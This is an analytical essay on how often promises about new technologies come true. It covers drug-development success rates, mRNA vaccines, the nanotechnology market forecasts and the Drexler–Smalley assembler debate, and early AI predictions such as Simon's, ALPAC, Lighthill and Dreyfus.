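Gene therapy and pig organs are famous cases, so they can't show how often biomedical promises come true. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis et al., 2003) tracked the 101 papers it found in six leading journals from 1979 to 1983 that clearly claimed a new way to treat or prevent disease. By October 2002, 27 of the technologies had reached a published randomised trial and 19 had at least one favourable trial. Five had a licence, and doctors used only one of them widely.

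The base rate is therefore about 5% for licensed use within two decades. This rate measures delivery, and most of the other 95% did not fail a test. *Materializing research promises* reports that three-quarters had never been through a randomised trial. Some of the findings may have been weak, while others may have been sound but had nobody to develop them. When one of a paper's authors worked in industry, the technology moved into clinical testing about eight times faster (95% confidence interval 3 to 19). Companies may have picked the better ideas, or may just have paid for the trials. A twenty-year cut-off also penalises slow technologies such as gene therapy, which would have scored zero in the United States in 2010.

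The odds are somewhat better for drugs that have already reached human trials, though estimates depend on what researchers count. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* uses an industry database. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) uses a public trial registry and also summarises earlier estimates.

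| Source | What it counted | Period | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues | 101 highly promising basic findings, to licensed use | Papers of 1979–1983, followed to 2002 | 5% |
| Earlier estimate in Schuhmacher and colleagues | 4,451 compounds at 835 mostly small companies, first human trial to approval | 2003–2011 | 10.4% |
| Earlier estimate in Schuhmacher and colleagues | 9,704 drug programmes at 1,779 companies, first human trial to approval | 2011–2020 | 7.9% |
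| Norstella | Drugs entering human trials, to approval | 2014–2023 | 6.7% |
| Schuhmacher and colleagues | 2,092 active ingredients at 18 large companies, to first approval | 2006–2022 | 14.3% |

The last figure, 14.3%, is higher partly because of how Schuhmacher and colleagues calculated it. They counted each active ingredient once and checked whether it won a first approval, whereas counts of programmes usually treat each disease a company tries a drug against as a separate attempt. The companies they studied are also large and experienced. The 14.3% is an average of company rates that range from 8% to 23%, and dividing the 274 approvals by the 2,092 ingredients gives 13%. Anyone using such a rate first has to decide which of these groups the new claim belongs to, and none of the rates measures how often claims about AI come true.

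The failure rate of drugs in human trials has hardly improved in sixty years. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) combined 25 studies and found that about 90% of drugs entering human trials failed in the 1960s, about 80% in the 1980s and about 91% in the 2010s. Several of its authors belong to organisations that promote or develop alternatives to animal testing, and they blame animal tests for much of the failure. That explanation is disputed, as their reply to a critic in *Six decades of evidence* shows. Companies with better methods may also attempt harder diseases, which would keep the failure rate high even as the science improved. The failure rates themselves are less disputed, and they are a reason to be sceptical of claims to have made drug development much more reliable.

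### Was the biotechnology revolution a myth?

In 2004, Paul Nightingale and Paul Martin argued in *The myth of the biotech revolution* that governments were basing policy on a transformation that had not happened. Research spending had risen steeply, but the output of new medicines had not kept pace. They thought that medical biotechnology was spreading slowly and incrementally, as most major technologies do, and that forecasts of rapid change in health care and economic growth were wildly optimistic.

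Later productivity figures largely support those who doubted that biotechnology had revolutionized drug discovery. The number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research has fallen about 80-fold since 1950, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. Biotechnology did not cause the decline, which began long before it, but a revolution in drug discovery should have reversed the trend.

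Biotechnology's record looks better when judged by its products. Humira, an antibody for arthritis and other inflammatory diseases, was already on sale when Nightingale and Martin wrote, and Schuhmacher and colleagues put its sales at nearly $200 billion by 2023. Biological drugs in trials also have a better chance of approval, at 9.1% against 5.7% for conventional small molecules, according to CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020*. That gap is an improvement but too small to call a revolution, and a biotechnology trade body helped to produce the analysis.

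Nightingale and Martin argued mainly that biotechnology was progressing more slowly than promised, and they were right. But promised treatments did arrive for sickle cell disease and haemophilia, as did vaccines, the most conspicuous example. Anyone who took the word "myth" to mean that they never would would have been wrong.

### mRNA, a promise that funders doubted too much

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries a gene's instructions to the part of the cell that makes proteins. In 1990 researchers injected it into the muscles of mice, which then made the protein it encoded. In principle, doctors could use mRNA to make a patient's cells produce a vaccine or a drug. But mRNA breaks down easily, is hard to get into cells, and caused inflammation. The biochemist Katalin Karikó failed to win grants for her mRNA work for much of the 1990s, and the University of Pennsylvania demoted her in 1995.

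In 2005 Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman showed that changing one of mRNA's chemical building blocks greatly reduced the inflammation mRNA caused. Few people paid attention at first. Fifteen years later, regulators in Britain and the United States authorised mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. In a trial of more than 43,000 people, the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech prevented about 95% of symptomatic cases. No regulator had licensed an mRNA product before the pandemic. Karikó and Weissman won a Nobel Prize in 2023.

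Grant reviewers in 1995 had sound technical reasons to doubt mRNA, and they were also rejecting many ideas that have never worked. The later success of mRNA does not show that a reviewer who gave it one chance in twenty was wrong. The clearer error came after 2005, when many people barely changed their estimates even though an experiment had removed one of the main objections. Some investors avoided this mistake and put about $600 million into the mRNA company Moderna when it listed its shares in 2018, although it had no product on sale.

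Treating the 5% base rate as zero would also be a mistake. A funder who had dismissed all 101 promises in the journals would have been right about licensed use 96 times, but would have missed the five treatments that were licensed.

### Clinical trials as a discount built into procedure

Drug regulation relies on required trials rather than on each official's judgment of how far to believe a company. Since 1962, US law has required companies to prove that a drug works, not only that it is safe, before they can sell it. They test the drug in stages, and can expose more people to it only as evidence accumulates. In Phase I, researchers usually give the drug to a few dozen people to study its safety and dose. In Phase II, they look for signs that it works, typically in a few hundred patients. In Phase III, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group, often thousands.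 The company then applies for approval.

In Norstella's data, 47% of drugs that entered Phase I passed it, as did 28% in Phase II and 55% in Phase III, and regulators approved 92% of those submitted to them. Multiplying the four rates gives the overall 6.7%. The chance of approval rises to about 14% for a drug that has reached Phase II (0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92), about 51% for one that has reached Phase III and 92% for one awaiting a decision. A drug starting Phase III therefore has only about an even chance of approval, however confidently the company announces the trial.

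This arrangement has a practical advantage over asking experts how much to believe, because nobody has to decide at the outset whether the company's promise is true. Each stage tests a narrower claim and permits only what that claim supports, so fewer people are exposed if the promise turns out to be false. The method depends on well-designed trials, and the 1995 panel complained that many gene therapy studies could not have shown a benefit even if there had been one.

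Clinical testing is also slow. Schuhmacher and colleagues put the time from the first human trial to approval at eight to ten years, and patients who would have benefited have to wait. The COVID-19 vaccines showed that some of the delay is avoidable, because developers overlapped the phases and governments paid for manufacturing before the results were in. Regulators still waited for the large trials. Some individuals can get a treatment before it is approved. Andrews received the pig kidney under the FDA's expanded access rules, which can allow seriously ill people to try an unapproved treatment when they have no good alternative.

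The stages restrain only those who have to go through them. Some clinics tell customers that their stem cell treatments are "FDA approved". According to *What are the current FDA-approved cell and gene therapies?* (2025), their products at best comply with a different set of rules, under which the agency does not regulate them as drugs. Customers who hear "approved" assume that somebody has tested whether the treatment works.

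Regulators can also narrow an approval after granting it. Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, is on the FDA's list of licensed products. But CGTLive's *Therapy Status Board* (2026) records that in November 2025 the FDA restricted the therapy to patients who can still walk and added its most prominent type of warning, for acute liver injury and liver failure.

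## What became of the promises and fears about nanotechnology?

Around 2000, supporters of nanotechnology promised another industrial revolution, while others warned that it could destroy life on Earth. The greatest hopes and the worst fears depended on the same imagined machine, so anyone who doubted that engineers could build it had reason to discount both. Governments spent tens of billions of dollars on nanotechnology, most of it on chemistry, materials and electronics that had little to do with the machine.

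### The trillion-dollar forecast

In March 1999 Mihail Roco of the National Science Foundation proposed a national research programme at the White House on behalf of several agencies. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and its first annual budget was $464 million. Roco (2023), in *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years*, counts about 80 countries with nanotechnology activities by 2005. US funding since 2001 comes to nearly $47 billion, including the $1.45 billion the president requested for 2026, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

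The programme defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres, "where unique phenomena enable novel applications". A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. At this scale, some materials are stronger, conduct electricity better or react more readily than in bulk.

The programme's best-known forecast came from an NSF workshop in 2000. Lab Manager's *Market Report on Emerging Nanotechnology Now Available* describes it as a global nanotechnology market of $1 trillion a year by 2015. *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development* gives it as about $1 trillion of products affected by nanotechnology in 10 to 15 years. These are very different claims. If a carmaker puts $10 worth of nanoparticles into a $25,000 car, $10 might count towards the first figure and $25,000 towards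 the second.

Market analysts usually estimated the size of the nanotechnology market by counting the full price of products that contained nanomaterials. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* quotes the consultancy Cientifica's example of a $100 dose of a drug that contains 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial but adds $100 to the total. The article compares this with colour pigments. Americans buy $2 billion to $3 billion of pigments a year, and nobody includes all the paint, plastic and cosmetics that contain them in the size of the pigment market.

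The research firm Lux forecast nanotechnology-related sales of $2.6 trillion for 2014. Assembly's *Nanotechnology Poised to Affect Manufacturing Worldwide* reported that only about $13 billion of that was for basic nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined Lux's work in 2006 and judged the foundation for such estimates "very modest".

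Later estimates differ just as widely. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Auxiliary Information on 2011 Testimony* (2011) includes a much lower forecast from another firm, BCC Research. In *Small science, big impact on the U.S. economy* (2023), Kiley, who works for the NNI's coordinating office, gives three totals for the United States alone.

| Source | What it counted | Place and year | Revenue |
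|---|---|---|---|
| BCC Research, in Senate Commerce Committee | Nanotechnology sales, mainly materials and tools | World, 2015 (forecast) | $26 billion |
| Roco | Products that need nanotechnology to be competitive | World, 2013 | $1,190 billion |
| Census Bureau, in Kiley | Companies that call nanotechnology research their main business | US, 2017 | $42 billion |
| Parnin Group, in Kiley | A selected list of nanotechnology companies | US, 2022 | $67–83 billion |
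| Parnin Group, in Kiley | The same, plus microelectronics and semiconductors | US, 2022 | $268–297 billion |
| Roco | Products that need nanotechnology to be competitive | US, 2020 | $750 billion |

The forecast came true two years early under Roco's count but would have fallen short by a factor of nearly 40 under BCC's. Both counting methods are defensible, but the published versions of the forecast allowed either. Roco also co-edited the report that contained the forecast, and he later announced the forecast's success.

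Computer chips explain a large part of the gap. Manufacturers had been shrinking circuits for decades, and once some features were smaller than 100 nanometres, analysts could count the chips as nanotechnology. Roco estimates that chips with features this small earned about 60% of semiconductor revenue in 2010, but chips with nanoscale behaviour earned only about 30%. The official definition requires unique phenomena as well as small size, so applying it strictly would have roughly halved the chip industry's contribution that year.

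Roco's figure of 6 million nanotechnology workers in 2020 comes from dividing the revenue estimate by $500,000 per worker, so it is not independent evidence for that estimate. Kiley compares nearly a trillion dollars of US revenue over two decades with about $40 billion of public spending, and infers a "tremendous multiplier effect". But chipmakers had strong reasons to keep shrinking circuits even without the NNI. Measuring what the programme added would require an estimate of what companies would have sold without it.

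### One label for many kinds of research

The National Academies review *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002) describes nanotechnology as "simply science and engineering carried out on the nanometer scale". Much of that work was old; tyre makers, for instance, had long strengthened rubber with carbon black, a soot made of nanoscale particles. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) calls nanotechnology an "umbrella term" that gathered existing research in physics, chemistry and biochemistry, and reports that some scientists found the label limiting as well as useful.

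When one label covers a whole field, the field's boldest promises can help raise money for its most ordinary work. An essay in The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians who discussed nanotechnology were thinking of machines that build things molecule by molecule, when much of the industry was making products like stain-free trousers. The essay favoured the bolder vision and may have exaggerated how many politicians shared it. Still, a legislator who heard only the word "nanotechnology" could easily have voted for funding with such machines in mind when the money would go to more ordinary products.

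Labels also distort track records. Roco reports that the number of nanotechnology papers grew more than elevenfold between 2000 and 2020, but researchers found those papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so some of the growth may have come from chemists adopting a fashionable word. Roco and Kiley both count mRNA vaccines as a nanotechnology success because the vaccines use tiny particles of fat to carry mRNA into cells. Biotechnology's supporters claim the same vaccines, so anyone who compares the two fields may count one success twice.

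The latest National Academies review, published in 2025, recommended that Congress rename the programme the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure" and concentrate on its laboratories and instruments. That aim is sensible but far more modest than an industrial revolution.

### Assemblers and grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler imagined molecular assemblers, machines that would position molecules precisely enough to build almost anything, including copies of themselves. They would manufacture goods without pollution, give people something close to immortality and make it possible to colonise the solar system. Drexler also warned that assemblers able to feed on ordinary matter might multiply out of control and consume the living world, a scenario known as "grey goo".

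Drexler illustrated the danger with a machine that copies itself every thousand seconds. After ten hours, one machine would have doubled 36 times and become more than 68 billion. In under two days the copies would outweigh the Earth, if they had not run out of raw materials long before. The arithmetic is right, but it gives no reason to think that anyone can build the first machine, or that the copies could find enough usable material and energy outside a laboratory.

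The computer scientist Bill Joy spread the warning in *Wired* magazine in 2000, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in 2002. The chemist Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, feared that such talk would make nanotechnology lose its public support. He also believed that Drexler's assemblers were physically impossible. In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Baum (2003) introduced the four letters in which the two men argued about whether assemblers could work.

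Smalley had first objected, in a 2001 article, that an assembler would need a separate "finger" to control each atom near the reaction. Because the fingers would be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. Drexler replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. An assembler would bring whole reactive molecules together, and the atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours. Smalley answered that larger building blocks would need even more fingers, because they have more atoms to keep in place. Drexler had the stronger argument in this exchange, because Smalley had mostly refuted a design that Drexler had never proposed.

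Drexler had mentioned enzymes and ribosomes, which carry out and organise chemistry in living cells, as examples of what can be done without fingers. Smalley replied that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water cannot produce steel, copper or silicon crystals. A machine that used enzymes would also need a way to make them, select the right one and replace damaged ones. The claim that enzymes need water was too strong, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some work in other liquids. But this did not help Drexler much, because he now explained that the proposed factories would contain no enzymes. They would use computers, conveyors and positioning devices to carry molecules to the right place in a dry environment. Holding the molecules in position would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart.

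Smalley and Drexler disagreed mainly about whether a machine could reliably produce the intended reaction. Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. To get the right one, he argued, the machine would have to guide many atoms at once along a particular path, which would require something very like an enzyme. Drexler proposed choosing different conditions or a different product whenever a reaction went wrong. Smalley suspected that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

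Drexler and Smalley could not settle the length of that list by letter, because doing so required experiments. Drexler relied on his calculations and on their having survived a decade of scrutiny. That is some evidence that they contained no obvious mistake, but surviving criticism is easier than building something. Smalley concluded that Drexler, by not providing a working strategy, had implicitly agreed that the idea could not work. That does not follow, since engineers often lack a working strategy for things that later turn out to be possible.

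Nobody has built the kind of assembler Drexler described, but experiments have achieved more limited results. In 2003, researchers in Japan used the tip of a microscope to remove single atoms from a silicon surface and put them back by mechanical contact. In 2013, chemists in Manchester reported a molecular machine that joined amino acids in a set order, though it worked in liquid and very slowly.

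Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and something close to one took place. After a workshop of experts in February 2005, the National Research Council committee that had looked at Lux's forecast concluded in *A Matter of Size* (2006) that nobody could reliably predict what range of reactions, error rates or speeds such manufacturing systems would achieve. It recommended funding experiments. This verdict was better than either man's because it left the possibility open without giving anyone a reason to plan around a date.

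Both men had interests in the debate beyond the chemistry. Smalley was a leading advocate of government nanotechnology research. After reading school essays by children who were afraid of self-replicating robots, he accused Drexler of having "scared our children". Drexler chaired an institute that promoted preparation for molecular manufacturing, and had argued that its dangers made vigorous American research essential. Institutions should examine a speaker's interests whether the speaker promises a technology or calls it impossible, because a promise can enlarge a budget and a denial can protect one.

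By 2004 Drexler, who had originated the fear of grey goo, was also playing it down, and his own version was milder than the one the public knew best. The letters describe factories with no roaming, replicating robots, and in a paper that year Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturers would not need to build machines that could survive in the wild. Someone might still build such machines deliberately.

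### The 2004 report and the risks of real particles

In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. A member of their working group wrote in Physics World that hardly a week went by without a scare story or news of a breakthrough. The group published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies: opportunities and uncertainties* in July 2004. The group found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating mechanical robots in the foreseeable future, and it put grey goo in an annex. It was much more concerned about the nanoparticles and nanotubes that companies were already making and workers might already be inhaling.

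The group worried about free particles, not everything called nanotechnology. A circuit etched on a chip cannot be inhaled, and particles fixed inside a solid product are unlikely to be. The size of free particles was a concern because it can change how a substance behaves in the body. A gram of particles 10 nanometres across has ten times the surface area of a gram of particles 100 nanometres across, and reactions with living tissue take place at the surface. Some nanotubes are also long, thin and durable, like asbestos fibres.

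Because the evidence was thin, the group recommended that factories and laboratories handle these materials as if they were hazardous, that regulators treat them as new chemicals, and that independent scientists assess them before companies used them in products such as cosmetics. Later research supported the group's priorities. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues found that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation in the abdomens of mice, while short or tangled ones did not. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans.

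Oversight came slowly. Britain invited companies to report their nanomaterials voluntarily from 2006 and received only about a dozen submissions in two years. The European Union has required cosmetics companies to label nanomaterials since 2013, and since 2020 has asked for specific safety information on nanoscale forms of chemicals. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a reporting rule in 2017. Andrew Maynard co-chaired the US government's working group on the health and environmental effects of nanotechnology. In The Conversation, he and a colleague also describe years of work on technical standards and on cooperation through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

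Funding for this work is shrinking. US agencies spent $53.9 million on the responsible development of nanotechnology in 2024, about 2.4% of the programme's spending, according to the National Science and Technology Council. The request for 2026 is $15.5 million, about 1.1%, and includes nothing for the agency that studies workplace safety. Some decline may be reasonable after twenty years of research, but the risk that the 2004 group ranked first has never received more than a small part of the money that the promises attracted.

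### Nordmann's "if and then"

In *If and then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann describes a mistake he thought was common in discussions of nanotechnology. An argument begins with a possible technology and ends with a consequence that demands attention now. For example, someone says that if assemblers become possible, a single escape could destroy the living world, so governments must decide how to control them. By the end, people treat assemblers as a fact and discuss how to control them without asking whether anyone can build them.

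Nordmann makes the same objection to enthusiasts. Someone who says nanotechnology might greatly extend human life, and then asks how to fund pensions, makes longer life seem more likely without offering evidence. Nordmann also argues that ethical attention is scarce, so experts who spend their time on imagined machines have less of it for workers handling nanotubes today.

The best reply is that some preparation has to begin before a capability exists. Drexler compared studies of assemblers to studies of spaceflight before Sputnik and to calculations about nuclear chain reactions before the Manhattan Project. Governments that waited for a finished bomb would have had no time to prepare for one. David Collingridge had made the general point in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects, and that by the time the effects are clear, changing course has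 become expensive.

The cases Drexler compares are not quite alike. When the Manhattan Project began, physicists had already split uranium atoms in the laboratory and measured the neutrons they released. Drexler had calculations but no comparable experiment. The reply therefore justifies preparing for some speculative technologies more than for others, and the amount should depend on how much of the route to each one researchers have already demonstrated.

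Institutions can prepare early for a technology while acknowledging that it may never arrive. Suppose an adviser gives assemblers a 2% chance of arriving within thirty years, and a 10% chance of causing a disaster if they do. The adviser should report a 0.2% chance of disaster and show both figures, so that anyone who disputes the first can revise the result. A workshop and a chapter in a review are a reasonable response to such a risk. An inspection system for machines that nobody knows how to build would be much harder to justify, and false alarms also do harm.

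Nordmann's claim about attention is also less certain than the point about logic. Alarm about grey goo seems to have added to the pressure for the British inquiry, which then directed attention to nanoparticles, so a far-fetched fear may have helped draw attention to a more realistic one. The alarm could still have crowded out other work, and nobody has measured which effect was larger.

Nordmann suggests that communicators judge plausibility by current trends rather than "radical novelty", and be prepared to defend what they say. Making Science Public's *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies*, a 2018 blog post, asks how anyone can do this when a technology is new and could develop in almost any direction. The question is fair, because although trends would have been a good guide to the plausibility of assemblers, they work badly when a single experiment removes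 a major obstacle, as one did for mRNA in 2005.

### Why "unique" was an awkward promise

The NNI promised "unique phenomena", a phrase that attracted funders but was difficult for regulators. Klaessig (2021), in *Traversing Technology Trajectories*, compares this with biotechnology, whose claims often built on ideas that both researchers and regulators had studied as students. A regulator who had learned how genes produce proteins could follow an argument about a bacterium that makes human insulin and work out which questions to ask.

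Nanotechnology attracted investors with the claim that familiar substances behave in unique ways at sizes such as 20 nanometres. This challenged regulators, who often identify a chemical by its composition and judge a new product by what they already know about the substance. Unless the claim was exaggerated, their existing safety data might not apply. In 2008 the EPA decided that a smaller particle size alone did not make a known substance a new chemical under American law, although it warned that carbon nanotubes might count as new.

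Klaessig, who represented an employer on a chemical industry panel, recalls an international standards meeting at which EPA officials asked why the proposed definition of a nanomaterial contained the word "approximately" and did not mention unique phenomena. Both points matter in practice, because an official deciding whether a rule covers a powder needs to know whether 105 nanometres is small enough and whether the powder has to behave unusually.

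Klaessig's comparison is qualitative, and Klaessig took part in these discussions. Biotechnology still had conflicts despite shared training, such as those over genetically modified crops. But the comparison offers a reason why regulators may struggle more with one new technology than another, even when both are similarly hyped.

### What transfers to other technologies

"Artificial intelligence" is also an umbrella label, covering spam filters, chess programs and frontier models. Like the trillion-dollar forecast, a forecast of revenue from "AI-enabled products" could come true because companies add a small AI feature to things they already sell. An institution that wants to learn from such a forecast should write down beforehand what will count, and separate the value of the AI component from the value of the whole product.

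Regulators can apply Klaessig's point by asking any promoter who calls a technology unprecedented which existing safety evidence no longer applies to it. If a company says its system is unlike any earlier software, that is also a reason to doubt that the usual software tests are enough. Klaessig uses driverless cars to compare AI with the two older fields, and suggests that past experience with automation is relevant. For example, a regulator who has dealt with autopilots already knows to ask what happens when a machine hands control back to an inattentive person.

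Maynard and his co-author draw a different lesson, arguing that nanotechnology succeeded partly because its developers consulted a wide range of people early on, and that AI developers have mostly failed to do this. Nanotechnology did avoid the public backlash many had predicted, despite some protests and a bombing campaign against researchers. But according to the 2018 blog post, public awareness stayed low throughout, and it is unclear whether the backlash failed to appear because of the consultation or in spite of it. Nanotechnology is therefore weak evidence that consultation prevents a backlash, though consultation may be worthwhile for other reasons, such as finding problems that specialists miss.

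The assembler dispute is a poorer guide to AI when evaluators can already test the disputed ability. No assembler existed to test in 2003, so Drexler and Smalley had to argue from chemical principles. Evaluators today can run a frontier model and observe many of the abilities that people disagree about. The comparison fits better when the promised or feared system does not exist yet. In those cases, an institution can ask each side which experiment would change its mind.

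## What do the earlier AI booms show about belief and disbelief?

AI researchers had working programs almost from the start, whereas Drexler and Smalley had no assembler to test. Institutions could measure what the programs did, but they still had to guess how much more the methods behind them could achieve, which most of the famous enthusiasts and sceptics misjudged.

### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

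In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics took seriously. He also expected most psychological theories to take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Simon's admission that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". Simon, Newell and J. C. Shaw had built one that found proofs of theorems. Others could tell two letters apart or play a fair game of checkers.

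Because Simon named tasks and a date, anyone could check his predictions. By his 1967 deadline, no computer was close to winning the chess title. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years late. In 1996, a program had proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra. A funder in 1957 would have been right to disbelieve the date but wrong to conclude that computers could never do these things.

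The early optimists were well qualified. A 1955 proposal for a summer meeting at Dartmouth College, which gave AI its name, suggested that ten researchers could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judge that this would have looked like the most reliable forecast available. The organisers had long experience of breaking down complex problems, and computers were already doing mathematics that had once required skilled people. Nobody knew then that ordinary English would be much harder for computers. But the limits of the hardware were a reason for doubt. One organiser had designed the IBM 701, which had about 9 kilobytes of memory. Anyone who expected intelligence from such machines had to assume that most of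 the brain's processing was unnecessary.

Later writers have exaggerated the hype of this period. Muehlhauser (2016) traced old forecasts to their sources for the funder Open Philanthropy. Simon famously said in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but Muehlhauser found that he also listed jobs in which people would keep an advantage. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained obvious errors. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, while 42% expected it to take more than 50. An official who asked the whole field would have heard a more cautious answer than one who listened to its best-known members.

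### ALPAC and machine translation

By 1964 the US government had been paying for research on machine translation, mainly from Russian, for about a decade. That year the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation. ALPAC published its findings in *Language and Machines* (1966).

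The committee had unusually good evidence. It cited an experiment in which people read Russian documents in three versions: a human translation, the raw output of the Air Force's machine, and the same output corrected by a person. In physics, readers of the raw output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of the human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Correction narrowed the comprehension gap to 13%, but it took time. The Air Force also paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for corrected machine translation, while outside contractors charged $33 for human translation.

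ALPAC also compared newer machine translations with those from a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM. The old sentences, such as "TNT is produced from coal", read better than the translations of a decade later. The demonstrators had used simple or selected text, whereas the newer systems were translating a real article on space biology. One of them gave alternatives such as "earth/land/soil". The committee called the early results "deceptively encouraging".

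The committee concluded that no one had achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that "none is in immediate prospect". It thought a sudden breakthrough very unlikely but did not rule one out. It also found computers useful for making glossaries for human translators. In a German experiment, translators with ordinary reference books took on average 66% longer than those with a computer-made glossary for the text. The committee therefore discounted only a claim about one task over a short period, and it was right. Useful general translation took decades more, and the neural networks behind today's services work very differently from the systems it examined.

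Readers took ALPAC's verdict further than the evidence supported. Before publication, an Academy committee worried that agencies would stop funding computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as well as translation. It attached a letter in which ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics. But Hutchins (1996) points out that most funded work on language processing at the time was on full machine translation, so cuts to translation were bound to hit the wider field. According to a standard AI textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the government cancelled all its funding for translation projects, though Nelson (1967) still listed projects at the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA, so the work did not stop at once.

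The committee's economic argument has held up less well than its tests. It saw little reason to mechanise an industry with fewer than 5,000 workers and a surplus of translators. It also dismissed unmet demand for one free translation programme, arguing that people will always want more of anything free. This was a reasonable way to plan a government budget in 1966, but free, instant translation later attracted enormous numbers of users who would never have hired a translator.

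### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council commissioned a review of AI in 1972, when grant applications were increasing. It chose James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, who spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) printed the review with replies from other scientists.

Lighthill divided AI into advanced automation, computer models of the brain, and a "bridge" between them, which was mainly building robots. The bridge included programs that played games or moved imaginary blocks around a table. He saw respectable progress in automation and brain modelling but almost none in the bridge, and he doubted that AI was a single field.

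Lighthill's main technical argument was about the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets larger. If a chess player has 30 legal moves per turn, there are 900 possible sequences after two turns and 729 million after six. Programs that worked on a small problem could therefore fail on a slightly larger one, and faster computers would help only a little. The successful programs avoided the explosion by using detailed human knowledge of a narrow subject. Dendral, for example, used built-in knowledge from chemists to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements.

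Lighthill's review was largely accurate about the state of AI in 1972. The best chess programs played like good club amateurs, machine translation had disappointed its funders, and general problem-solving programs performed poorly on real problems. Lighthill also reported that most people studying the subject did not expect highly general learning systems before 2000, and none appeared. But some of the narrower judgements failed within the 25 years that Lighthill tried to foresee. He wrote that machine reading of handwriting seemed "completely out of reach", yet by the late 1990s American banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. He also thought money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", but dictation software for home computers was on sale by 1997.

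Deep Blue, which also won in 1997, supports Lighthill's account in one respect, because it combined enormous speed with rules for judging positions that experts had helped to tune. The account stopped holding in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero surpassed every human player by playing against itself, given only the rules of the game.

Lighthill had weaker evidence than ALPAC because he ran no experiments and measured no outputs. John McCarthy, another of the Dartmouth organisers, complained in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many authors but no specific papers. McCarthy had an interest in defending the field, but readers could check this complaint. In a reply printed with Lighthill's report, the psychologist Stuart Sutherland argued that the supposed bridge was basic research, meant to find general principles of intelligent behaviour. He doubted that the other two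 categories could flourish without it.

Lighthill had supported work on automation and the brain, yet the British academic establishment lost confidence in AI as a whole for almost a decade. Lighthill was partly responsible for this overreach, since poor results from robots in the 1960s could not show that research into general principles was misguided. The effect was also mostly British. Hirsch-Kreinsen (2023) reports in *Artificial intelligence* that German AI researchers, who were just getting organised, hardly noticed the criticism, and one historian whom Muehlhauser quotes calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Britain's "AI winter" would have been a poor guide for an institution judging the state of the technology, because it reflected the mood of one funder.

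### What Dreyfus got right

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI earlier and more fundamentally. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) argued that programming excluded three ways people handle information: keeping things in view at the edge of awareness, separating the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. A chess player, for instance, may sense that one side of the board matters before examining any move. Dreyfus concluded that computers could manage simple and formal tasks, but that progress on the rest would need machines "of an entirely different sort", whose only known prototype was the brain.

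In 1965, Dreyfus predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, and identified ambiguity and context as the reasons language would be so hard for computers. He also noticed a cycle in which early success led to grand claims, then unexpected difficulty and disappointment. Armstrong and colleagues consider much of this astonishingly accurate for 1965. Muehlhauser, who had expected the critique to be weak, judged it largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons.

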